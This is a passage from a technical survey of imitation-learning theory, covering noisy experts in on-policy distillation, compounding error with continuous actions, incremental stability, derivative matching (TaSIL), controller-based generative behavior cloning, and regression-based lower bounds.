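Misspecification does not explain every case in which interaction helps. In on-policy distillation, a student language model writes an answer, a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each next token of that answer, and the student moves towards them. Developers often find that this beats training on text the teacher wrote, even when teacher and student have the same architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suggest that the cause is noise in the teacher. In their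 model the learner wants to match a clean expert $\pi^\star$ but can observe only

$$\pi^\star_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^\star+\eta\,\nu .$$

At each step the noisy expert follows the clean one with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$, which may depend on the state. The learner is initially assumed to know $\eta$ and $\nu$.

Offline, the noise mislabels states and also changes which states the demonstrations visit, because the expert carries out the noisy actions. Consider a corridor of $H$ rooms where two candidate experts act identically until the last room, and any noisy action before that leads to a dead end. A demonstration reaches the last room with probability $(1-\eta)^{H-1}$. For $H=50$, this is about one demonstration in 175 at 10% noise and one in 56,000 at 20%. Until a demonstration reaches the last room, no offline method can tell the two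 experts apart, even though both are deterministic and the learner knows the noise exactly.

Sriraman and colleagues show that a natural correction of log loss does about as well as the corridor allows. The learner fits $\pi_\eta$, the noisy version of each candidate, to the demonstrations and returns the clean version of the best one. Its squared Hellinger distance to the clean expert is at most of order

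$$(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-H-2}\;\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ comes from a condition they call $\kappa$-domination. It requires that, in every state, the noise satisfies

$$\nu(u\mid x)\le\kappa\big(\pi(u\mid x)+\pi'(u\mid x)\big)$$

for the clean expert $\pi$, any candidate $\pi'$, and every action $u$ that at least one of them might take. Noise may fall freely on actions that neither policy ever takes, but it must not swamp an action that one of them takes rarely. Deterministic policies always satisfy the condition with $\kappa=1$.

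### On-policy distillation and the return of the horizon

An interactive learner can walk down the corridor itself, reach the last room every time, and ask the noisy expert what to do there. The answer may be wrong, but the learner does not act on it, so the mistake does not spoil the rest of the episode. A few repetitions are enough to identify the expert.

The general guarantee compares two sets of answers on the learner's own states. Let $\hat\pi$ drive, and at every state record an action drawn from the noisy expert $\pi^\star_\eta$ without carrying it out. Call the distribution of these records $P^{\hat\pi,\pi^\star_\eta}$, and let $P^{\hat\pi,\hat\pi_\eta}$ be the same with answers from the learner's own noisy version. Under $\kappa$-domination,

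$$D^2(P^{\pi^\star},P^{\hat\pi})\lesssim\frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^2}\;D^2\big(P^{\hat\pi,\pi^\star_\eta},P^{\hat\pi,\hat\pi_\eta}\big),$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The exponential factor has gone, and so has every other explicit dependence on $H$. The right side is also at most a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers, in either direction. This divergence, an average difference in log probability, is close to the loss that developers minimize in on-policy distillation. The difference is in who drives. Usual practice samples the student's text at random, while the theorem has the student act as it will after training, for instance by always choosing its most probable token.

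Without $\kappa$-domination, the number of episodes needed depends on the horizon again, even for interactive learners. Suppose two candidate experts each deviate from a common routine with probability $u$ at every step, one by turning left and the other by turning right, and the noise turns left or right with equal probability. The candidates' trajectories differ with probability of about $Hu$. With noise, however, a small change of $u$ in an action's frequency adds only order $u^2$ to the squared Hellinger distance at each step, for a total of order $Hu^2$ over the episode. With $H=50$, $u=0.002$ and 20% noise, about ten episodes with a clean expert would identify the candidate, but it would take about 3,000 episodes of the noisy expert's answers. If $H$ rises to 500 while $Hu$ stays the same, the number rises to about 30,000.

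Sriraman and colleagues prove that the problem is unavoidable. For any noise level between 0 and 1 there is a problem with three actions and two candidate policies on which every interactive learner needs at least order

$$\frac{\eta H}{(1-\eta)^2\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to reach a risk of $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm NAIL comes within a factor of about $H/\eta$ of this. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, drives with the weighted mixture, and then shifts weight towards the candidates whose noisy versions best predicted the expert's answers. It needs order $H^2\log|\Pi|/\big((1-\eta)^2\varepsilon^2\big)$ episodes for a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon$.

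Under $\kappa$-domination, one algorithm achieves a rate that does not depend on $H$, but it tests candidates one by one and needs a number of episodes proportional to $|\Pi|$ rather than $\log|\Pi|$. This makes it impractical with a million candidates. It is not known whether any algorithm in this general setting can achieve both a horizon-free rate and a logarithmic dependence on $|\Pi|$.

It is possible for a deterministic expert, even when the learner doesn't know the noise. Suppose $\eta$ is at most $\alpha$ and the noise gives no action more than probability $b$. The expert's true action then has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, and any wrong action at most $\alpha b$. If $\alpha(1+b)<1$, the true action is always the most likely answer. A variant of NAIL uses this margin to reach an expected squared distance of order

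$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\big(1-\alpha(1+b)\big)^2\,n}.$$

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on an arithmetic task in which a small transformer adds 31 digits modulo 7 and writes out the running totals. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time and produced only random digits after its first error, so only 0.3% of its demonstrations were entirely correct. Behavior cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from a million noisy interactions, while two methods in which the student always wrote its most probable token reached perfect accuracy. With a clean teacher, behavior cloning learned fastest, as the 2024 theory predicts.

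The comparison puts behavior cloning at a disadvantage because the noise makes everything after an early error worthless, and the offline baseline did not use the correction for known noise analyzed in the theorem. In shorter or less noisy versions of the task, a little noise sometimes helped cloning, perhaps because it showed the student unusual states.

They also trained a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to imitate a teacher with a billion, using school mathematics problems. The clean teacher solved 59.9% of the test problems. They made a noisy teacher by sampling its tokens so randomly that it solved none. With the noisy teacher, only the two methods whose students output the most probable token improved on the student's initial 9.1%. With the clean teacher, every on-policy method clearly beat behavior cloning, and the best reached about 40%. Noise can't explain that advantage,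 which more likely came from misspecification because the student was much smaller than its teacher.

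## From zero-one loss to L2 loss for continuous actions, 2022 to 2025

The guarantees for discrete actions mostly depend on how often the learned policy's action differs from the expert's. But continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor torques, are real numbers, which a policy almost never predicts exactly. In the lane-keeping example, the policy that steers back by half has a bias of 0.01, so its action is wrong at all 100 steps and its average zero-one error $\varepsilon$ is 1. The quadratic bound $\varepsilon H^2$ is then 10,000, although the total cost cannot exceed 100 and the policy's true evaluation risk is 1.96.

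Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, raise the same objection to a later bound by Xu, Li and Yu (2020). That bound uses the total variation distance between the expert's and learner's action distributions. If both policies are deterministic, this distance is 1 in every state where their actions differ. The learner's mean squared error can therefore become arbitrarily small without improving the bound, unless it reaches zero.

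### Exact prediction from samples

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in general, no learner can get most actions exactly right, even for a single prediction with no dynamics. In their setting, the state $z$ is a random point between 0 and 1, and the expert's action is $g(z)$, a number between $-1$ and 1. The function $g$ is 1-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most $\delta$ when $z$ moves by $\delta$. The learner sees $n$ exact pairs of states and actions.

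The learner can achieve a small L2 error by copying the action from the nearest sample, since the gaps between samples are about $1/n$ wide and $g$ cannot change much across a gap. The root-mean-square error is then of order $1/n$, or at most about 0.0007 with 1,000 samples. But the minimax zero-one error is 1 for every $n$, even if the learner can randomize.

For the proof, the adversary draws the function at random:

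$$g(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}w_i\cos(2\pi i z),\qquad w_i\ \text{uniform between } -16^{-i}\text{ and }16^{-i},\qquad D>n.$$

The weights shrink so quickly that every such function is 1-Lipschitz. Each sample gives the learner one linear equation for the $D$ unknown weights, so when $D > n$, $n$ samples leave some combinations of the weights undetermined. Given the data, these combinations still have a probability density. The value of $g$ at a new point depends on them, except at isolated points, so it has a density too, and any prediction the learner makes is wrong with probability 1.

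With $D=2$, a single sample at $z=0$ determines $w_1+w_2$ but not the two weights separately. At $z=1/4$ the function equals $-w_2$, which lies within $1/256$ of zero, so a prediction of 0 there is off by at most 0.004 but is almost certainly not exact.

The argument requires more unknowns than samples. If the learner knew that the expert's function contained only five cosines, five samples at typical points would determine it. The impossibility result applies to rich classes, such as all 1-Lipschitz functions. Simchowitz and colleagues extend the proof to functions with $s$ bounded derivatives, where the zero-one error is still 1 even though the L2 error falls like $n^{-s}$.

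The same happens with the distances between probability distributions used in the discrete theory. For a deterministic expert, total variation distance is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's.

| Measure of error | Minimax value after $n$ samples | Bound on evaluation risk that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | order $1/n$ | the Lipschitz bound below |
| Zero-one loss, total variation | 1, the maximum | the quadratic bound of 2010 |
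| Hellinger distance | its maximum | the log-loss bound of 2024 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | infinite, in both directions | none |

When the squared Hellinger distance is at its maximum of 2, the log-loss bound $4R_{\max}D^2$ is $8R_{\max}$, which is more reward than any policy can lose. We therefore can't use these bounds to determine whether imitation fails with continuous actions. Rounding every action to a grid would make the actions discrete, but the dynamics can amplify the rounding error.

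### Lipschitz Q-functions

The performance difference lemma applies even when predictions are inexact. If $Q^{\hat\pi}$ is $L$-Lipschitz in the action, it gives the earlier bound $R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)\le L\cdot R_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi)$, which shrinks with the L2 error. In the discriminator game, the test functions are now Lipschitz instead of merely bounded, so the distance between action distributions is the Wasserstein distance. Maran and colleagues prove the bound in that form for endless episodes with discounted rewards, and credit similar bounds to Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015) and to Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018).

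The bound is only useful if $L$ is moderate. The standard estimate comes from Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010). Suppose that a change of $\delta$ in the state or action moves the next state by at most $L_p\delta$ and the reward by at most $L_r\delta$, and that the policy's action changes by at most $L_\pi\delta$ when the state moves by $\delta$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per step,

$$L=\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)}\qquad\text{provided that}\quad \gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)<1 .$$

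Maran and colleagues call this condition "very demanding and often unrealistic". It requires heavy discounting, dynamics that pull all states together, or a policy that hardly reacts to the state. In the lane-keeping example, $L_p=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, so the condition holds only if $\gamma$ is below $2/3$, which means looking only about three steps ahead. Yet the policy halves every offset, and its $L$ is below 2 at any horizon. The formula adds the effect of the steering to the effect of the offset, as if both pushed the car the same way, but the steering cancels half of the offset.

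But the formula is sometimes exact. Maran and colleagues give an example in which the state grows by 15% per step until it reaches 1 or $-1$, and the reward equals the state. With $\gamma=0.75$, the formula gives 7.27, which is the true maximum slope. With $\gamma=0.9$, the state grows faster than discounting shrinks the reward, so the slope at zero is infinite and no $L$ exists. They therefore prove a weaker property, which holds whenever the dynamics, rewards and policy are Lipschitz: a change of $\delta$ alters the expected total by at most order $\delta^\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ that depends on the problem. In this example $\alpha$ is about 0.75, so reducing the action error a hundredfold improves the bound only about thirtyfold.

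### Exponential incremental stability

Control theory has a condition that takes such cancellation into account. The dynamics $f$ are exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants $C\ge1$ and $0<\rho<1$ such that any two runs, one with states $x_h$ and inputs $u_h$ and the other with $x'_h$ and $u'_h$, satisfy

$$\|x_{h+1}-x'_{h+1}\|\le C\rho^{h}\,\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{h}C\rho^{\,h-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\| .$$

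The bound on the effect of a different starting state, or of a different input at any one step, shrinks by the factor $\rho$ at every later step. The constant $C$ allows the effect to grow at first. A policy and the dynamics are jointly stable if the same inequality holds when the policy chooses the actions and $u_k$ is a disturbance added to them.

The policy that halves every offset satisfies the inequality with $C=1$ and $\rho=0.5$. If a constant disturbance $\delta$ acts on a jointly stable system, the states shift by at most $C\delta/(1-\rho)$. For $\delta=0.01$ this bound is 0.02, which is where the biased policy settled. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie use the unstable system $x_{h+1}=2x_h+u_h$ in their slides, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*. In that system, the same disturbance moves the state by 10.23 in ten steps. They remark that such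 systems occur in aeronautics but are less common in robotic manipulation.

Joint stability of the learned policy and the true dynamics gives a value for $L$. Suppose that $\hat\pi$ is deterministic and its action changes by at most $L_\pi\delta$ when the state moves by $\delta$. Change one action by $\delta$ and let $\hat\pi$ drive from then on. The cost of that step changes by at most $\delta$. After $j$ more steps the state differs by at most $C\rho^{j-1}\delta$ and the policy's action by at most $L_\pi$ times as much, so the cost there changes by at most $(1+L_\pi)C\rho^{j-1}\delta$. Adding everything up gives

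$$\delta+(1+L_\pi)\sum_{j\ge1}C\rho^{\,j-1}\delta\;\le\;\delta+\frac{(1+L_\pi)C}{1-\rho}\,\delta\;\le\;\frac{C(2+L_\pi)}{1-\rho}\,\delta ,$$

where the last step uses $C/(1-\rho)\ge1$. Hence

$$R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)\le\frac{C(2+L_\pi)}{1-\rho}\,R_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi).$$

With $C=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, the constant is 5, so an expert risk of 1 guarantees an evaluation risk of at most 5. The true evaluation risk is 1.96. The constant does not depend on the horizon, so the bound on the ratio of the two risks does not grow with episode length. A policy that corrects only 1% of an offset per step has $\rho=0.99$ and a constant of 201.

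### Why the learner cannot guarantee stability

The constant only applies if the learned policy is stable together with the true dynamics, which the learner doesn't know. For example, on a road that slopes gently towards the middle of the lane, a car that nobody steers loses a tenth of its offset at each step and so returns to the middle. An ordinary car on this road obeys $x_{h+1}=0.9x_h+u_h$, and its expert steers by $-0.4x$. A second car has its steering reversed and obeys $x_{h+1}=0.9x_h-u_h$, and its expert steers by $+0.4x$. Each expert halves its own car's offset at every step, but the ordinary car's expert would increase the reversed car's offset from $x$ to $1.3x$.

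If every demonstration starts in the middle and stays there, the recordings from the two cars are identical. A learner that returns the ordinary expert's policy with a bias of 0.0001 has an expert risk of 0.01 over 100 steps in either car, but in the reversed car the offset exceeds 1 after 31 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that pairs of systems exist where each is stable alone and with its own expert, but unstable with the other system's expert. In the car example, the learner could avoid this instability by never steering, but the demonstrations in the pair used for their lower bound rule this out.

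If the learner knew the dynamics, it could reject every policy that is unstable under them. It would not reject the expert's own policy, so it could still fit the demonstrations well, and the constant above would apply to the policy it returned. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this search might take a great deal of computation, because it has to check the stability of each candidate. An offline learner cannot run the search, however much computation it has, because it lacks the necessary information about the dynamics.

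### Assumptions on Q-functions or on the dynamics

Reinforcement learning theorists usually assume that Q-functions are bounded, belong to the discriminator's class, or are weighted sums of known features. These assumptions work for any dynamics, including random ones, and the performance difference lemma turns them into a bound in one line.

Simchowitz and colleagues object that the relevant Q-function depends on the learned policy as well as on the dynamics and the cost. Assuming that it is Lipschitz for every policy the learner might return means assuming that no such policy destabilizes the system, which is what is in doubt. A problem that violates this assumption is not necessarily pathological. In the example, both cars are stable, and each expert is stable in its own car. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore prefer to make assumptions about the dynamics and the expert and derive what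 follows for the learner.

In the slides, Simchowitz and colleagues state without proof a theorem that connects the two views. If the set of possible costs is rich enough, the learned policy's Q-functions share a Lipschitz constant exactly when the policy and the dynamics are incrementally stable. Both conditions then describe the same property of the learned policy. The remaining dispute is whether one may assume that property. An engineer can examine the machine and the expert before training, but the learned policy does not exist yet, which is a good reason to put the assumptions on the machine and the expert. But those assumptions are much weaker. As the two cars show, stability of the dynamics, both on their own and under the expert's control, is not enough to limit the damage from a small imitation error.

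The guarantees of 2021 to 2023 closed this gap by giving the learner more than recordings. Tu and colleagues (2021) assumed that the learner could force its policy to be as stable as the expert's. Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *TaSIL* that this is difficult to enforce in practice and that the implementation relied on heuristics.

### Matching the expert's derivatives

TaSIL (Taylor series imitation learning) requires stability only of the expert. The learner imitates the expert's actions and their derivatives, which describe how the actions would change if the state changed slightly.

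The analysis treats the learner's errors as disturbances to the expert's driving. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest distance between the learner's and the expert's states when both start in the same place, and let $\Delta$ be the learner's largest action error on its own states. If the expert and the dynamics are jointly exponentially stable, then $\Gamma\le G\Delta$ with $G=C/(1-\rho)$. But the demonstrations only contain the expert's states. On those, let $\Delta_0$ be the largest error in the action and $\Delta_1$ the largest error in its derivative. A learner that has drifted by up to $\Gamma$ then makes an error of at most about $\Delta_0+\Delta_1\Gamma$, ignoring terms of order $\Gamma^2$. Putting the two inequalities together gives

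$$\Gamma\le G(\Delta_0+\Delta_1\Gamma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Gamma\le\frac{G\Delta_0}{1-G\Delta_1}\quad\text{if } G\Delta_1<1 .$$

In the original lane-keeping example, the expert steers by $-x/2$ and $G=2$. A learned policy $0.01+kx$ has $\Delta_0=0.01$ and $\Delta_1=|k+0.5|$. For $k=-0.4$ the bound is 0.025, which equals the offset at which that policy settles. For the policy that ignores offsets and the one that steers outward, $G\Delta_1$ is at least 1, so there is no bound. The derivative error therefore distinguishes policies with the same expert risk.

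Pfrommer and colleagues also cover experts with weaker stability. If a disturbance of size $d$ moves the expert's states by at most order $d^{1/r}$, with $r\ge1$, the learner has to match the first $\lfloor r\rfloor$ derivatives. Order $\varepsilon^{-r}/\delta$ demonstrations are then enough to keep $\Gamma$ below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, provided the policies are smooth and the learner's class contains the expert's policy. Exponential stability is the case $r=1$. If the effect of a disturbance shrinks faster than $d$, matching the actions alone is enough. Pfrommer and colleagues tested learners that matched zero, one and two derivatives in an artificial system whose response to disturbances could be adjusted. Performance worsened at about the levels of stability that the theory predicts for each.

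On simulated walking robots, behavior cloning with first derivatives nearly matched or beat DAgger and DART, a method that disturbs the expert during the demonstrations so that the data include recoveries. The experts were neural networks, so software could compute their derivatives. For other experts, one can estimate derivatives by asking for the action at slightly shifted states. Doing this one coordinate at a time takes at least 17 extra answers per recorded state for the two-legged walker and 376 for the humanoid. A human driver could hardly provide these answers, and ordinary recordings do not contain them. The method also addresses only the changes in the state distribution that the learner causes. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) develops a version meant to be safe and robust to other changes.

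### Imitating controllers instead of actions

Some good experts are not incrementally stable. For example, a driver may pass an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from a position slightly further over, so a tiny difference in position grows into a large one. Human demonstrators may also choose a side at random and then stick to it, so their actions depend on the past. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) allows for such experts by moving the stability requirement from the expert to the algorithm.

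Their learner has access to a synthesis oracle, a procedure that turns every demonstration into a sequence of simple controllers

$$u=\bar u_h+K_h\,(x-\bar x_h),$$

where $\bar x_h$ and $\bar u_h$ are the recorded state and action. On the recorded path the controller repeats the expert's action. Away from it, the matrix $K_h$ steers back towards the path. Block and colleagues assume that these controllers make the system exponentially incrementally stable near each demonstration. In the lane-keeping example, where every recorded state and action is zero, the oracle might supply $K=-0.5$, which the recordings cannot reveal.

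The learner then trains a diffusion model on short blocks, or chunks, of controllers. A diffusion model generates samples by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policy samples a chunk of controllers based on the most recent states, runs it, and then samples the next. An error in a sampled controller still disturbs the system, but the controller's feedback keeps the disturbance from growing.

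The guarantee does not require the learner to reproduce the expert's distribution in total variation. Block and colleagues remark that the problem would be trivial if it could, but that the expert's actions are usually too concentrated for this. They pair the learner's states and actions with the expert's as favorably as possible and bound the probability $p_\varepsilon$ that a pair differs by more than $\varepsilon$, at the worst step of the episode. With $J$ chunks,

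$$p_\varepsilon\le J\,\tau(\varepsilon)+\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb E\big[W_j\big].$$

Here $W_j$ is the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over controllers for chunk $j$, averaged over the expert's recent states. The factor $c$ depends on the stability constants. The function $\tau(\varepsilon)$ bounds how much the learner's distribution can change, in total variation, when its observation moves by $\varepsilon$. The errors add up over the chunks instead of multiplying.

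Using total variation in $\tau$ causes no problem because $\tau$ compares the learner with itself. The learner can reduce $\tau(\varepsilon)$ to order $\varepsilon/\sigma$ by adding random noise of size $\sigma$ to its observations. Engineers often add such noise during training. Block and colleagues also add it when the policy acts, and prove that in the worst case the guarantee fails without noise at that stage. The noise increases the factor in front of the fitting error from $1/\varepsilon$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

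In a simulation of a quadrotor drone, a policy trained on the controllers from one demonstration outperformed a policy trained on the raw actions from ten. The comparison is uneven because the controllers contain information about the dynamics that the raw actions lack. To compute the controllers, the oracle needs a smooth model of the system's behavior near each demonstration, for instance from a simulator, but it does not have to plan the whole task. Many robots have a built-in controller that moves them to a requested position, and this can play the same role. Tasks in which a robot makes and breaks contact with objects remain difficult because the dynamics change abruptly at contact.

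## Turning a regression problem into an imitation problem, 2025

The two cars show how a small error can grow, but they do not separate the two minimax risks. Every recorded state and action is zero, so a learner can copy the expert's recorded behavior exactly, which makes its expert risk zero and leaves no error to amplify. To separate them, Simchowitz and colleagues need a task that no learner can fit exactly, whose best possible error is known, and that can be placed inside an imitation problem without becoming easier or harder. They use regression, the estimation of an unknown function from examples, and treat it as an imitation problem with one step.

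### Regression without noise

Let the inputs $z$ be points in a $k$-dimensional ball of radius 1, drawn from a known distribution $D_{\text{reg}}$, and let $\mathcal G$ be a class of possible functions. The adversary picks a function $g$ from $\mathcal G$. The learner sees $n$ pairs $(z_i,g(z_i))$ and returns an estimate $\hat g$. The minimax L2 regression risk is

$$M_{\text{reg}}(n)=\inf_{A}\ \sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E\Big[\Big(\mathbb E_{z\sim D_{\text{reg}}}|\hat g(z)-g(z)|^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big],$$

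where the outer average is over the sample. There is no label noise, because a deterministic expert always gives the same answer and the recordings are exact.

As with the sums of cosines, the class must be too rich for $n$ samples to determine $g$. Simchowitz and colleagues use all functions whose values and first $s$ derivatives are at most 1 in size, where $s\ge2$, and draw the inputs uniformly from the ball. For this class, $M_{\text{reg}}(n)$ is of order $n^{-s/k}$.

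If we divide the ball into about $n$ cells of width $n^{-1/k}$, each contains about one sample. Within a cell of width $w$, a function with $s$ bounded derivatives differs from a polynomial of degree $s-1$ by at most order $w^s$. A learner that fits such a polynomial to a few neighbouring samples therefore has an error of order $n^{-s/k}$.

Random samples do not fill the cells evenly, however, and an imitation learner cannot choose where the demonstrations start. Krieg, Novak and Sonnleitner (2021), in *Recovery of Sobolev functions restricted to iid sampling*, prove that this does not change the rate. For each point, their algorithm finds the smallest cone-shaped neighbourhood with enough well-spread samples and fits a polynomial there. The probability that this neighbourhood has to be wider than $t$ is at most of order $e^{-ct^kn}$ for some constant $c$, so large gaps are too rare to affect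 the average error. They do increase the largest error in the domain by a power of $\log n$. Krieg and colleagues also describe a high-dimensional example in which random sampling needs only about 1.5 times as many points as optimal placement.

With noise, the learner sees $g(z_i)$ plus a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. It now has to average many samples, which requires wider cells. A cell of width $w$ contains about $nw^k$ samples, so averaging reduces the noise to about $\sigma/\sqrt{nw^k}$, while the polynomial's own error is still $w^s$. For $\sigma=1$ the two are equal at $w=n^{-1/(2s+k)}$, and the resulting error is

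$$n^{-s/(2s+k)},$$

a rate that *Kriging prediction with isotropic Matérn correlations* (2019) credits to Stone (1982).

For $s=2$, $k=2$ and $n=1000$, ignoring constants, the noiseless rate gives $1000^{-1}=0.001$ and the noisy rate gives $1000^{-1/3}=0.1$. Halving the error takes twice as many samples without noise and eight times as many with it. Extra smoothness also reduces the error much more in the noiseless case. *Tight Nonparametric Convergence Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that the squared error cannot fall faster than $1/n$ with noise but can fall like any power of $1/n$ without it.

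The usual noisy rate hides $\sigma$ in its constant, so letting $\sigma$ go to zero does not recover the noiseless rate. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, prove a formula that covers both. For the smooth functions considered here, the minimax risk is of order

$$n^{-s/k}+\min\Big\{1,\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big)^{s/(2s+k)}\Big\}.$$

They let the learner choose the sample points. The table evaluates the formula for $s=k=2$, again without constants.

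| Noise level $\sigma$ | $n=1000$ | $n=8000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The two terms are equal when $\sigma=n^{-s/k}$, which is when the noise is as large as the noiseless error. With 1,000 samples, recordings accurate to 0.01 are already in the noisy regime, so assuming exact recordings favors the learner. This only strengthens a lower bound. Noisy recordings cannot make the problem easier, because a learner with exact recordings could add noise to them.

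Dimension matters more than noise in many real tasks. With $k=20$, $s=2$ and 1,000 samples, even the noiseless rate is $1000^{-0.1}\approx0.5$. Halving it takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

### Why the errors must be small and common

A low average error can come from small errors on most inputs or from large errors on a few. The difference matters because the cost of a step cannot exceed 1, so unstable dynamics can turn an error of 0.001 into an error of 1 but cannot make an error of 1 any larger.

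Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with inputs $1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$, where $2^{-j}$ has probability proportional to $1/j^2$. The function can be $1$ or $-1$ at each input, independently of its values at the others. The learner knows the value at every input in its sample. At any other input, its best prediction is 0, which is always off by exactly 1. After 1,000 samples, the unseen inputs have a total probability of about 0.022, so the L2 risk is about $\sqrt{0.022}\approx0.15$. The paper gives this risk as order $1/n$, but with these probabilities it is of order $n^{-1/4}$. The example holds at either rate, because the risk goes to zero while the error at each unseen input stays at 1.

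Suppose the dynamics multiply every error by 1,000, up to the maximum of 1. The table compares the dyadic example with a hypothetical smooth problem in which half of all new inputs have an error of 0.001.

| | Dyadic inputs | Smooth function |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an error | 1 | 0.001 |
| Share of new inputs with such an error | 0.022 | 0.5 |
| Average error | 0.022 | 0.0005 |
| Average error after amplification | 0.022 | 0.5 |

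Amplification has no effect in the dyadic example, but it makes the average error in the smooth problem a thousand times larger. The rare states in the 2020 lower bound for discrete actions resemble the dyadic inputs. A wrong action in those states is completely wrong from the start, so it can do more harm only by lasting for more steps, which multiplies the harm by at most $H$.

To exclude such cases, Simchowitz and colleagues define an in-probability risk. For a probability $\delta$, it is

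$$M_{\text{reg,prob}}(n,\delta)=\inf\Big\{\epsilon:\ \inf_A\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\Pr\big(|\hat g(z)-g(z)|>\epsilon\big)\le\delta\Big\}.$$

The probability is over the sample, the new input $z$ and any randomness in the learner. If $M_{\text{reg,prob}}(n,0.1)=0.001$, then for any tolerance below 0.001, every algorithm has probability at least 0.1 of an error larger than the tolerance on some function in the class.

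By Markov's inequality, $M_{\text{reg}}(n)$ is always at least $\delta\,M_{\text{reg,prob}}(n,\delta)$. (The paper has $\sqrt\delta$ in place of $\delta$, which is too strong when the errors are confined to a few unlucky samples, but only the constants depend on this.) The converse can fail, and Simchowitz and colleagues make it an assumption. They call a regression problem typical if there are constants $\kappa$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every $n$,

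$$M_{\text{reg,prob}}(n,\delta)\ \ge\ \kappa\,M_{\text{reg}}(n).$$

Errors of nearly the minimax size then occur with constant probability, no matter how large the sample is. The dyadic example violates the condition. With $n=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the learner is exactly right on about 97.8% of new inputs, so its in-probability risk is zero, although its L2 risk is 0.15. The same happens for any other fixed $\delta$ once $n$ is large enough.

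### The lower bound from bumps

The smooth class is a typical case, and the proof also gives the lower bound of order $n^{-s/k}$. The adversary uses bump functions, which are positive inside a small ball and fall smoothly to zero at its edge. A bump of radius $w$ can have a height of order $w^s$ and satisfy the limits on the derivatives, because each differentiation divides the size by about $w$. The $s$-th derivative is therefore of order 1, and the lower ones are smaller.

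The adversary fills the domain with non-overlapping balls of radius $w=n^{-1/k}$ and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it contains a bump. The bumps do not overlap, so their sum also belongs to the smooth class. Each ball has a probability of about $1/n$ under the uniform distribution. The probability that it contains none of the $n$ samples is therefore

$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^n\approx\frac1e\approx0.37 .$$

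In an empty ball, the learner has no information about the coin. Near the centre, the function is either zero or close to the full height of the bump, so any prediction is wrong by at least about half that height in one of the two cases. The chance of such an error at a new input is at least the product of three factors: the share of the domain near the centre of some ball, the probability 0.37 that the ball is empty, and the probability one half that the coin gives the case where the prediction is wrong. None of these factors shrinks as $n$ grows, so errors of order $w^s=n^{-s/k}$ occur with at least a constant probability that depends only on $k$.

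The paper's proof uses $1-(1-w^k)^n$, the probability that a ball contains a sample, where it should use $(1-w^k)^n$, the probability that the ball contains none. With $w=n^{-1/k}$, the correct value is about $1/e$, as above, so the correction changes only a constant and the result still holds.

For $k=s=2$ and $n=1000$, the balls are discs of radius 0.03 and the bumps have height of order 0.001. A rough count gives at least 250 discs, and a new input falls near the centre of one with probability about $1/16$. The chance of an error is then about $\tfrac1{16}\times0.37\times\tfrac12$, or 1%. This constant falls exponentially with the dimension, so the theorem is more useful for showing how risk changes with $n$ and $H$ than for estimating its absolute size.

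Any $s\ge2$ and any $k$ are allowed, so for every positive rational $q$ there is a typical problem whose risk falls like $n^{-q}$. Simchowitz and colleagues use this to show that compounding error does not depend on the regression being hard. For example, with $s=20$ and $k=2$ the risk falls like $n^{-10}$, and the embedding works equally well.

### Three properties of the embedding

The next step is to hide $g$ in an imitation problem. Each instance now consists of an expert $\pi_{g,\xi}$ and dynamics $f_{g,\xi}$, labeled by the function $g$ and a hidden parameter $\xi$ of the dynamics. The general argument lets the expert and the dynamics depend on the time step.

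A variation on the two cars shows what the instances must satisfy. Suppose each episode starts on a random patch of road $z$ whose slope pushes the car sideways by $-\tau g(z)$ during the first step, for some small $\tau > 0$. The expert knows the road and steers by $\tau g(z)$, so the car is in the middle of the lane at step 2 and stays there. From step 2 onwards, the car behaves like either the ordinary or the reversed car, and $\xi$ records which.

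**The first action encodes the regression target.** There is a fixed unit vector $v$, a known policy $\pi_0$ and a function $\mathrm{proj}$ that reads the regression input off the starting state, such that

$$\pi_{g,\xi}(x_1)=\pi_0(x_1)+\tau\,g\big(\mathrm{proj}(x_1)\big)\,v .$$

The input $z=\mathrm{proj}(x_1)$ has distribution $D_{\text{reg}}$, and one can also draw a starting state $x_1$ that matches a given $z$. In the car example, $v$ is the sideways direction, $\pi_0$ never steers, and $\mathrm{proj}$ returns the patch of road.

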